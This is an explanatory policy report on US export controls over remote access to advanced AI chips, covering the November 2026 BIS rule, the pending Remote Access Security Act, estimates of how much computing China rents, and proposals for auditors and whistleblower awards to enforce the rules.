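# Limits of Market-Based Enforcement for Export Rules on Remote Access to AI Chips

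## Export controls on AI chips, and why rented computing fell outside them

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The United States has used them since 2022 to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. Under one proposal for policing the chip rules, called market-based enforcement, the government would set the terms for paying private parties, such as accredited auditors and whistleblowers, to find violations.

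An auditor can check where a chip is by going to look at it. Since November 2026, some American rules have also depended on who uses a chip over a network, which is much harder to see. For most of the history of cloud computing, that kind of use fell outside export law because of how the law describes what it regulates.

### What an export rule can depend on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by lawyers at Freshfields. An export takes an item out of the United States. A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, so a chip resold from Singapore to Shanghai is still subject to American rules. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or purpose within one foreign country. "Items" include commodities, software and technology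 (technical knowledge such as designs and manuals), but not services. The president has delegated the power to BIS, which exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

BIS controls chips that match a description on its Commerce Control List. Each entry has a classification number, technical specifications and licence requirements. Advanced AI chips fall under number 3A090, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and can go to most places without a licence.

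Whether a sale then needs a licence can depend on the destination, the end user or the end use. Destination is the simplest of the three. Nvidia may not sell its Blackwell chips to customers in China, but it has been able to supply them to a data centre in Malaysia. The end user is the person or company that finally receives or uses the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people it regards as a threat, and a supplier may need a licence to sell a listed company a part that an unlisted company in the same country could buy without one. The end use is what the item is for. A computer that needs no licence for use in an accounting office needs one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to design missiles in certain countries.

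Checking these conditions requires different amounts of knowledge. A customs officer can read the destination off a shipping document. Identifying the end user means finding out who the buyer is and who owns it, and the end use may not have begun when the goods are shipped.

### Renting instead of buying

A company that needs computing power can use someone else's chips over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud provider. Export lawyers call this remote access. The industry sorts cloud services into three types, following definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the customer gets raw computing and decides what to run on it. In Platform as a Service (PaaS), the provider also manages the tools and operating environment, and the customer brings its own programs and data. In Software as a Service (SaaS), the customer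 uses a finished program, such as web-based email, that runs on the provider's machines.

Suppose a company in China wants to train a language model on chips it cannot lawfully buy. An operator in Malaysia buys the chips and installs them in its own data centre. The Chinese company's engineers log in from China, upload their code and training data, and start the job. Weeks later they download the trained model, which is a large file of numbers. Throughout, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data moves between the two countries.

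ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, has made an arrangement of this sort. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Reuters reported in *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) that the company was working with a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips, could cost more than $2.5 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, Aolani would own and operate the cluster, and had been leasing servers with Nvidia's older H100 chips to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani ran only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and it was not clear who was paying for the expansion. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for sending high-performance American chips abroad, but The Decoder pointed out that the chips ByteDance would use were to stay in Malaysia.

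### The advisory opinions

The legal basis for such rentals was a few letters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A company unsure how the EAR apply to its business can write to BIS, describe the facts and ask for an advisory opinion. BIS publishes some of its answers, and its *Advisory Opinions* page lists three on cloud computing, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

Only the first deals directly with the sale of computing power. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) answered an unnamed applicant's question about providers that let customers store data or run programs on the providers' machines. BIS concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals on how to use the system, would be an export,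 but providing the computing was not. The provider also did not become an exporter when a foreign customer took the results of its computing home, since the customer got the main benefit of doing so. Because the service was not subject to the EAR, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

BIS kept one restriction in place. Americans need a licence to provide any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, and BIS held that renting out computing could be such a service. Being aware of a high probability that the service will assist such work counts as knowing. But the applicant had told the agency that a provider has "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer", so a provider would rarely have this knowledge.

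The letter also dealt with a limit on remote use that was already in the EAR in 2009. An exception called APP let companies ship certain computers abroad without a licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, in person or over a network. The applicant argued that a cloud system assigns work to whatever machine is free, so nobody could tell whether a given user was on a computer shipped under the exception. BIS accepted this and decided that the limit did not apply to cloud computing where one could not distinguish access to individual systems. The agency thus set aside a rule on remote use for the cloud, in part because compliance was impossible to observe, many years before AI chips became a concern.

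The 2011 opinion addressed whether a provider needed licences for foreign IT administrators who could see customers' files. The question arose because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS said the provider did not need licences because it was not the exporter. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, thought this hard to reconcile with the idea of a deemed export, and noted that it seemed to leave the customer responsible for what the provider's employees might see.

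The last of the three, the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. BIS found that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The opinion cited the 2009 letter as its starting point, which confirmed the letter.

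Letters like these are a weak basis for an industry to rely on. A division director signed the 2009 opinion, which ends with a warning that different facts might lead to different obligations. Providers still relied on it. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, observed that cloud companies had built their compliance work for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export.

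### What Chinese firms did with the gap

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them, and the rental generally needed no licence as long as the provider exported nothing controlled to China. In a remark relayed by TechSpot, a data centre executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted current hardware and a lawful arrangement.

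Chinese companies' deals to rent computing abroad grew large. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state have also sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. Carnegie notes that the rentals were not secret and were legal at the time, unlike chip smuggling, in which someone physically moves hardware to a prohibited destination.

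Rented computing was never entirely free of export controls. In 2025 BIS warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if that access might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The warning depended on end use, so it did not cover customers whose purpose was commercial or whose stated purpose the provider had no reason to doubt.

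### How much computing China rents

The figure cited most often in this debate is 670,000 H100-equivalents, which is said to raise China's access to advanced computing by about 60 percent. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit for adding up chips of different strengths.) IAPS used the figure in its case for new legislation. The figure comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post in the newsletter The Substrate, where it is the lower end of a range that extends to about nine million.

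King estimated the lower end of the range by adding up what journalists and other public sources had reported about Chinese companies renting American chips. For the upper end, she estimated how much computing there was to rent in total. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what American AI laboratories use at the cloud providers leaves about 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's other customers, King arrived at nine million. That is the most China could conceivably rent, and King did not suggest that it rents close to that much.

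The upper end of the range relies on sales figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns Nvidia's chips from earnings statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending, because the companies do not publish a full breakdown. The lower end includes only reported deals, and the reports do not always separate running clusters from planned ones. The 36,000 chips in Malaysia, for example, were still a plan when the news came out. King thought the true number was probably near 670,000 if the reports were accurate, but her main finding was that nobody knows how much computing goes to customers who could not buy the chips. If cloud providers keep count, they do not publish the totals or, as far as she knew, share them with the US government.

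Analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk got a somewhat higher figure, about one million H100-equivalents, from a simulation that repeats the same calculation with different plausible inputs. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they complained that the estimate should not have needed so much guesswork and called for the US government to get a view into cloud providers' operations.

The 60 percent figure also depends on how much computing power China is assumed to have already. It implies that China would otherwise have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the amount China had bought lawfully or made itself by the end of 2025, if one works backwards from the percentages in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Including Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips brings China's total to roughly two million, and the same rented computing would then raise it by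 about a third. Either way, the amount is large enough to matter for policy, but the percentage is only a rough estimate because it divides a sum of press reports by an uncertain base.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to give BIS clear authority over rentals. An earlier attempt stalled in the Senate after 2024. The current bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate and license remote access, alongside export, reexport and in-country transfer. The act itself would not forbid any rental, because BIS would still have to write the rules.

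The House and Senate are considering quite different versions of the Remote Access Security Act. The House version, H.R. 2683 (Bill Sponsor, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), is short and broad. The Senate version, S. 3519 (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), is narrower on nearly every point. Senator David McCormick and three colleagues from both parties introduced it in December 2025.

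| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies based there or with an ultimate parent there, and persons under those governments' jurisdiction |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a Service only |
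| Risk the Commerce Secretary must find | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

The bills' provisions on means of access have drawn the most specific criticism. Under the Senate text, BIS could regulate a Chinese company that rents bare machines and trains a model on them. IAPS objected that the same company could train the same model on a managed platform and fall outside the definition, and recommended adding Platform as a Service. The House text has the opposite problem, because it appears to cover finished software as well, including access to American AI models. That is a much broader power than its sponsors usually describe. The difference on risk may matter as much in practice, since an agency can act more easily on a harm that could occur than on one it must first demonstrate.

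Both texts could cover chips inside the United States as well as abroad. The Carnegie Endowment considered this sensible, because restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

The bill was still before the Senate at the end of July 2026, when Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. No Senate vote on it had been reported by early December. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee, which has S. 3519 before it, heard from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip exports. Days later, Senator Jim Banks urged colleagues to pass export-control measures in the defence bill without delay, as IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks said the package included legislation from McCormick and others, but that description could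 fit more than one bill.

BIS issued an interim final rule in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new requirement applies to the shipment of the chip, which BIS has always had the power to control. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the exporter and the other parties know about whom the data centre will serve.

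## What the November 2026 rule requires someone to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department issued it without prior notice and comment. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once and invites comments afterwards, here until 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order, BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for artificial intelligence, so the rule's "SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

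A new section of the EAR, § 744.24, covers rented computing. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

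Each condition depends on a different fact, and different people hold those facts.

| Element | Fact that would settle it | Who holds the fact | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered item | Model of chip or server | Exporter and data centre operator | Physical |
| "Knowledge" | What the exporter knew, or avoided knowing, when it shipped | Exporter | State of mind |
| Access "to or for" a company, direct or indirect | Every rental contract down to the final user | Operator for its own customers, resellers for theirs | Contract |
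| Headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | The chain of ownership | The customer and its owners | Ownership |
| More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Number and model of chips serving those companies | Operator, sometimes a reseller | Physical count, divided up by contract |
| "Linked data centres" | How sites share work and data | Operator | Network design |
| Change of use after export | Who used the chips before, and who uses them now | Operator | Contract |
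| Exemption for commercial recommender systems | What the customer's programs do | Customer | Purpose |

A visitor to the building could identify the chips and count them. Finding out anything else in the table requires someone to produce documents, open up computer systems or answer questions truthfully.

### The licence attaches to the hardware

BIS has clear power only over the movement of chips, so § 744.24 applies to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of hardware. A rental matters only as the hardware's intended use. The EAR usually exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a chip stays under the control even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

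Regulating hardware rather than rental makes little difference for a data centre that has yet to receive its chips, since somebody must ship the chips before anyone can rent them. But when a provider already owns its chips, there is no shipment left to license. BIS covered such providers partly through the concept of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in what an item is used for. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips to serve European customers and two years later starts renting them to Chinese companies, above the threshold. The chips have not moved, but the change of use counts as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale.

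Some providers were serving Chinese companies before the rule came out, so their use of the chips has not changed. BIS gave them until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a provider that buys new chips every year, but one with a full building, a customer committed for five years and no plans to expand has less to lose, unless BIS uses some other power against it.

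BIS applies § 744.24 to data centres "wherever located", but the section leaves out those in the United States. When Nvidia sells a chip to a data centre in Virginia, it exports nothing, so the sale doesn't require this licence. Chinese firms could therefore move their rentals to US data centres, as the Carnegie Endowment had warned.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the general definition in the EAR, a person has "knowledge" of a circumstance if they are aware of a high probability that it exists or will come about, even if they are not certain. "Reason to know" is a variant of the same term. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts they have or wilfully avoids learning them. For example, if a small Malaysian firm orders 5,000 chips and the supplier's sales file contains a draft lease of the whole cluster to a company in Hangzhou, the supplier cannot protect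 itself by leaving the draft unread.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has for years told exporters to watch for "red flags", such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product. If there is no red flag and no specific rule to the contrary, an exporter may generally rely on what the customer says. Under the stricter November rule, BIS expects data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

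A January 2026 policy, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, set a precedent for this. BIS began to consider exports to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Among other conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the recipient had to screen its own customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

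The exporter must have the knowledge at the time of the transaction. To penalise an exporter, an enforcer therefore has to prove both what the data centre was going to do for its customers and what the exporter knew about it on the day of shipment. A technician who sees a Chinese company's jobs running on the machines has good evidence of the use, but the evidence of what the exporter knew is in sales correspondence and salespeople's memories, perhaps on another continent. Even a complete file can be hard to interpret, because an exporter who honestly knew nothing and one who took care not to ask may leave much the same papers.

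### Whose computing it is

The rule includes the words "direct or indirect" because cloud capacity often reaches its users through resellers. If an operator leases 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which sublets them to twenty customers, the operator's records list only the reseller. Only the reseller's contracts show whether any of the twenty is Chinese and how many chips that customer has, and one of the twenty may also be a reseller.

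The word "for" seems to extend the rule further. A software company in Thailand might train a model that a Chinese firm has commissioned and will own. Nobody from the Chinese firm would log in, so the data centre's access records would look normal. The commission would be recorded in a contract between the two companies, which the data centre has no reason to see.

Once the users are identified, someone has to trace who owns them. BIS already applied this test to chip exports. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever that company operates, so a Beijing company cannot get around the controls by buying through its Singapore subsidiary. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, moved this requirement to a different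 part of the EAR. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied.

BIS said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had applied all along, including to foreign subsidiaries of D:5 companies. It also allowed genuine data centre operators whose activities were consistent with the EAR to keep using and servicing the chips they had until further notice. The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and, in BIS's description, extends the control on buying chips to using them over a network.

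A test based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent may not cover some companies with Chinese ties. A company with several Chinese minority shareholders may have no Chinese parent, and a company founded in Shenzhen can move both its head office and its holding company to Singapore. The due diligence duty is broader because it covers any direct or indirect ownership or control. A provider may therefore find Chinese shareholders and still have to work out whether they make a licence necessary. Company registers contain some of the information needed to decide this, and the owners have the rest.

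### How many chips the threshold allows

TPP has an exact formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers do in their advertised speeds. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the calculation uses the one that gives the highest result.

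Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to pass the threshold.

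The reported totals suggest that the systems ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia hold about 72 B200s each. Five such systems would exceed the limit, and ByteDance planned to use about 500, so the deal would be more than a hundred times the limit and would exceed it however the computing was counted. Deals near the limit are harder to assess because only the computing that serves companies from D:5 or Macau counts, and the building may hold far more. An inspector who counts a hundred identical cabinets can't tell from the count which five a Chinese company has rented.

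BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether a provider has to add its customers together. BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to computing for "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same data centre, each is well below 12,000,000 TPP, but together they are above it. On the stricter reading, which counts them together, a provider must know who owns even its small customers before it can tell whether it needs a licence.

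TPP also doesn't account for how long a rental lasts, because it measures speed. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year can do far more computing than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second has access to more than 12,000,000 TPP.

The provision on linked data centres prevents an operator from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large cluster between two buildings. Data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers would be over the threshold if linked and under it if not. An engineer can find the cable between them, but proving that the sites work as one requires examining how the operator has configured its systems. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves D:5 and Macau companies from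 the rest, and said companies should send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

The link provision does not appear to stop a customer from dividing its business among unconnected providers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten such providers would have 7,000 chips, about nine times the threshold. None of the ten would be over the threshold, and only the customer would know the total. Training a single large model this way would be slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would be practical to run many smaller jobs or serve a finished model to users.

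### The exemption for recommender systems

A provider that has established all of this may still not need a licence. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next, saying that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exemption makes the licence requirement depend on what the customer is computing. ByteDance, for example, needs computing both to recommend videos on TikTok and to train language models. The chips, their owner and the contract can be the same for both. In an IaaS rental, the provider has to rely on the customer's stated purpose and what it can infer from the outside. The customer can also change the purpose by loading different software, without moving a chip or amending the contract.

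### Five countries with a simpler test

The other main part of the rule depends on where the chips are sent. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The licence requirement applies whether or not a Chinese company will use the chips, so an enforcer can learn much of what they need to know from a shipping document and a site visit.

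Ownership does matter for buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, which are exempt from the country requirement if the chip supplier meets certain reporting duties. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, described these reports as monthly. The exemption does not extend to § 744.24. An American cloud company could receive chips in Malaysia without a country licence but still need a licence under § 744.24 if it intended to rent chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese customer.

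BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. The Commerce Department will watch for such countries, and the possible consequences include restrictions on their exports to the United States, new licence requirements for chips and a lower standing in the American export control system. People and companies involved could face temporary export bans or be added to the Entity List. A government that wants to avoid these consequences has to find out what the data centres in its country are doing, and it starts with less information than their operators have.

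### The dispute over earlier rentals

In the rule, BIS also commented on the legal status of data centres that had already been giving Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster called these assertions "significant but contestable". Many providers had relied on the 2009 advisory opinion. Wiley's view, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, was that American export controls had not barred such access before November 2026.

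Even if that is right about computing services, the sale of the chips is a separate matter and could still be disputed. Since 2023, chips destined for a company with a Chinese parent have needed a licence. If an operator bought chips specifically to fill one Chinese company's order, the government could argue that they were destined for that company, even though the operator owned them. The operator could reply that it was the end user and that its customer received only a service, as BIS had reasoned in 2009. The outcome matters for enforcement because a provider that fears a penalty for past rentals has a reason not to disclose them when it applies for a licence to continue.

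### Reactions up to December 2026

Much of the early comment in Washington was about who had written the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in Stan's report. BIS will still have to interpret the rule for companies and decide on their applications. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as an important step, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

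Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) cited analysts who thought closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. Investors evidently worried too, as shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian data centre stock, fell as much as 19 percent during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

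Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, initially told data centre operators on 18 November to follow the new restrictions, but said he was also asking Washington to clarify them. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify 117 approved data centre projects once the United States had officially communicated its requirements. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) included a call for clearer guidance and support for companies dealing with the licences.

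By 1 December the government had become more critical. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position is hard to reconcile with the rule, because the country requirement exempts American companies and applies to all others.

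Johari told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in Malaysia. He wanted the United States to share the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He said he was concerned about illegal re-export to China. A list of importers would help with that, because officials could visit each company and check that its chips were still there. To enforce § 744.24, officials would also need to know who was renting the chips, which they could not learn from the importers' names.

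## Market-based enforcement: who is paid to find violations

Market-based enforcement lets accredited firms, insiders or the chip companies themselves earn money by detecting or preventing violations. A government that does not know who is renting the chips in its data centres can use this approach instead of sending out more inspectors. The government still defines violations and punishes them.

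Companies already pay people to look for export violations. A chip maker's compliance department screens buyers, keeps records and trains sales staff. Its job is to keep the company out of trouble, and it reports to managers, who decide whether to tell the government. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, urged chip companies to do more. They suggested software that scans for signs of smuggling, contracts that forbid resale and regular audits of distributors' sales data, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). They acknowledged that such voluntary measures work only if companies carry them out well and the industry supports them.

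Compliance staff also depend on end-use certificates and letters of assurance, which are essentially customers' descriptions of themselves, according to NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024). A buyer who plans to evade the rules will not disclose that on the form.

Contracting out differs from market-based enforcement. BIS could hire a company to visit data centres and pay it for each visit, but the money would come from BIS's own budget, so funding from Congress would limit the number of visits. In a market-based scheme, the money comes from the companies that trade in the goods or from those that break the rules, and the private party usually has more say over how to look for violations.

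| | Who pays | Who looks | What triggers a payment or penalty | What the government still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance department | The company | Its own staff | Staff draw salaries whatever they find | Investigates and penalises the company |
| Government contractor | The taxpayer | The contractor | Completing the work | Chooses and buys each inspection |
| Export auditor (proposed) | The importer | An accredited firm | A fee for auditing, a penalty for not carrying out the plan | Accredits firms, approves plans, investigates reports |
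| Whistleblower award (proposed) | The violator, through its fine | Anyone with original information | A fine that the government collects | Investigates, proves the case, collects the fine |
| Qui tam suit (proposed) | The violator | A private plaintiff | A court award or settlement | Decides whether to take over the case |
| Laboratory test (in force) | The exporter | An independent US laboratory | A fee for testing, loss of qualification | Sets the criteria, decides on the licence |
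| Easier exports for secure chips (proposed) | The chip maker | The chip maker, through features in the chip | A higher export limit, loss of certification | Certifies the features |

### Export auditors

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald propose that BIS accredit independent, for-profit firms to check on goods after delivery. Foreign importers of certain classes of exports would have to hire one of these firms.

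Suppose the scheme applied to a data centre in Malaysia importing 5,000 chips. The data centre would choose and pay an auditor from among the firms BIS had accredited. Before the auditor could take the job, BIS would also have to approve its plan for detecting diversion. An inspector would visit at a random time, check that the number of servers was as expected, and select a few for closer inspection. Aarne and Grunewald regard random visits as the standard method but would leave auditors free to develop cheaper ones. If the auditor found evidence suggesting a violation, it would have to report its own client to BIS, which would then investigate.

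Auditors would check different things for different goods. Chipmaking machines are large, expensive and rarely smuggled, but a factory can buy them lawfully to make older types of chip and then use them to make advanced ones. Auditors of these machines would verify the end user, the end use or both. For AI chips, Aarne and Grunewald say auditors would mainly verify the end user, and in particular that nobody has moved the chips to an illegal location. Their concern is smuggling, and they cite a CNAS estimate that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. In describing the scheme, they do not discuss remote access, and they mention end use only for chipmaking machines.

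An auditor who did only this would pass the Malaysian data centre as long as all 5,000 chips were in place, even if a company in Hangzhou was renting every one of them. BIS would approve the audit plans, so it could reject any plan that ignored rental contracts. The auditor would then need access to the operator's customer files as well as its server halls.

BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. An auditor that followed a weak plan and missed a violation would not face that penalty, so the scheme's quality would depend heavily on what BIS required the plans to include.

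Aarne and Grunewald see two ways for BIS to introduce the audit requirement. It could create a licence exception, which would let companies make certain exports without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions. Using an approved auditor would be one of those conditions. Or BIS could keep the licence requirement and write the audit into each licence. An exception would save BIS from reviewing every sale, but the auditor would become the main check on the importer. With a licence condition, BIS would examine the buyer before shipment and the auditor would follow up afterwards. The November 2026 rule has created more licences that could include this condition, including those for Malaysia and for data centres with large Chinese customers.

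Aarne and Grunewald mention several kinds of companies that could apply to be auditors: the Big Four accounting firms, testing and certification companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV, manufacturers, and new specialist firms. The choice could matter for remote access, since certification companies are used to checking equipment, while accounting firms are used to reading contracts and tracing payments. BIS would not have to choose, because importers could hire any firm that met its standards.

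Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that three full-time BIS employees could start the proposed programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. They point out that BIS does similar work in its Validated End-User programme, under which approved foreign companies can receive certain goods without individual licences. BIS officials vet those companies, read their periodic reports, coordinate site visits and can withdraw approval. It is less clear whether 6 to 14 people could also investigate the violations that auditors reported.

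The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as one such mechanism. The Commerce Department could require audits or choose another mechanism, such as checking a chip's location over a network. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could prepare. The objection is fair, and Aarne and Grunewald's random visits would address it. But the bill's stated test is whether chips have gone to the wrong place, so an audit that met that test could still miss a prohibited rental.

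### Awards for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers often know about a violation because they work for the company or deal with it, but they need a reason to risk reporting it. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would offer them a share of the fine. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025 and modelled it on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

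The version of the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that passed in May 2026 would let the Commerce Secretary pay an award to a person whose original information led to a fine. The award would be 10 to 30 percent of the amount collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) notes that BIS can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. An illegal sale worth $100 million could therefore lead to a fine of $200 million and an award of $20 million to $60 million. If the violator was a small reseller that could not pay the fine, the whistleblower would get little or nothing.

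The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, as introduced, would require the Secretary to pay an award when the fine exceeded $1 million and would allow no award for smaller fines. The Senate version has no minimum fine, but it makes awards discretionary (the Secretary "may" pay), so even someone who exposed a very large violation could not be sure of receiving one.

People who are not American citizens could claim awards under either version. IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the bill says this matters because most export violations happen abroad. It cites an anonymous tip that led Singapore to arrest three people in early 2025 over AI servers worth $390 million as evidence that foreign insiders will come forward. The bill excludes federal employees acting within their duties and individuals on certain government lists, including the Entity List. An ordinary employee of a listed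 Chinese company could apparently still qualify, because the employee would not personally be on the list.

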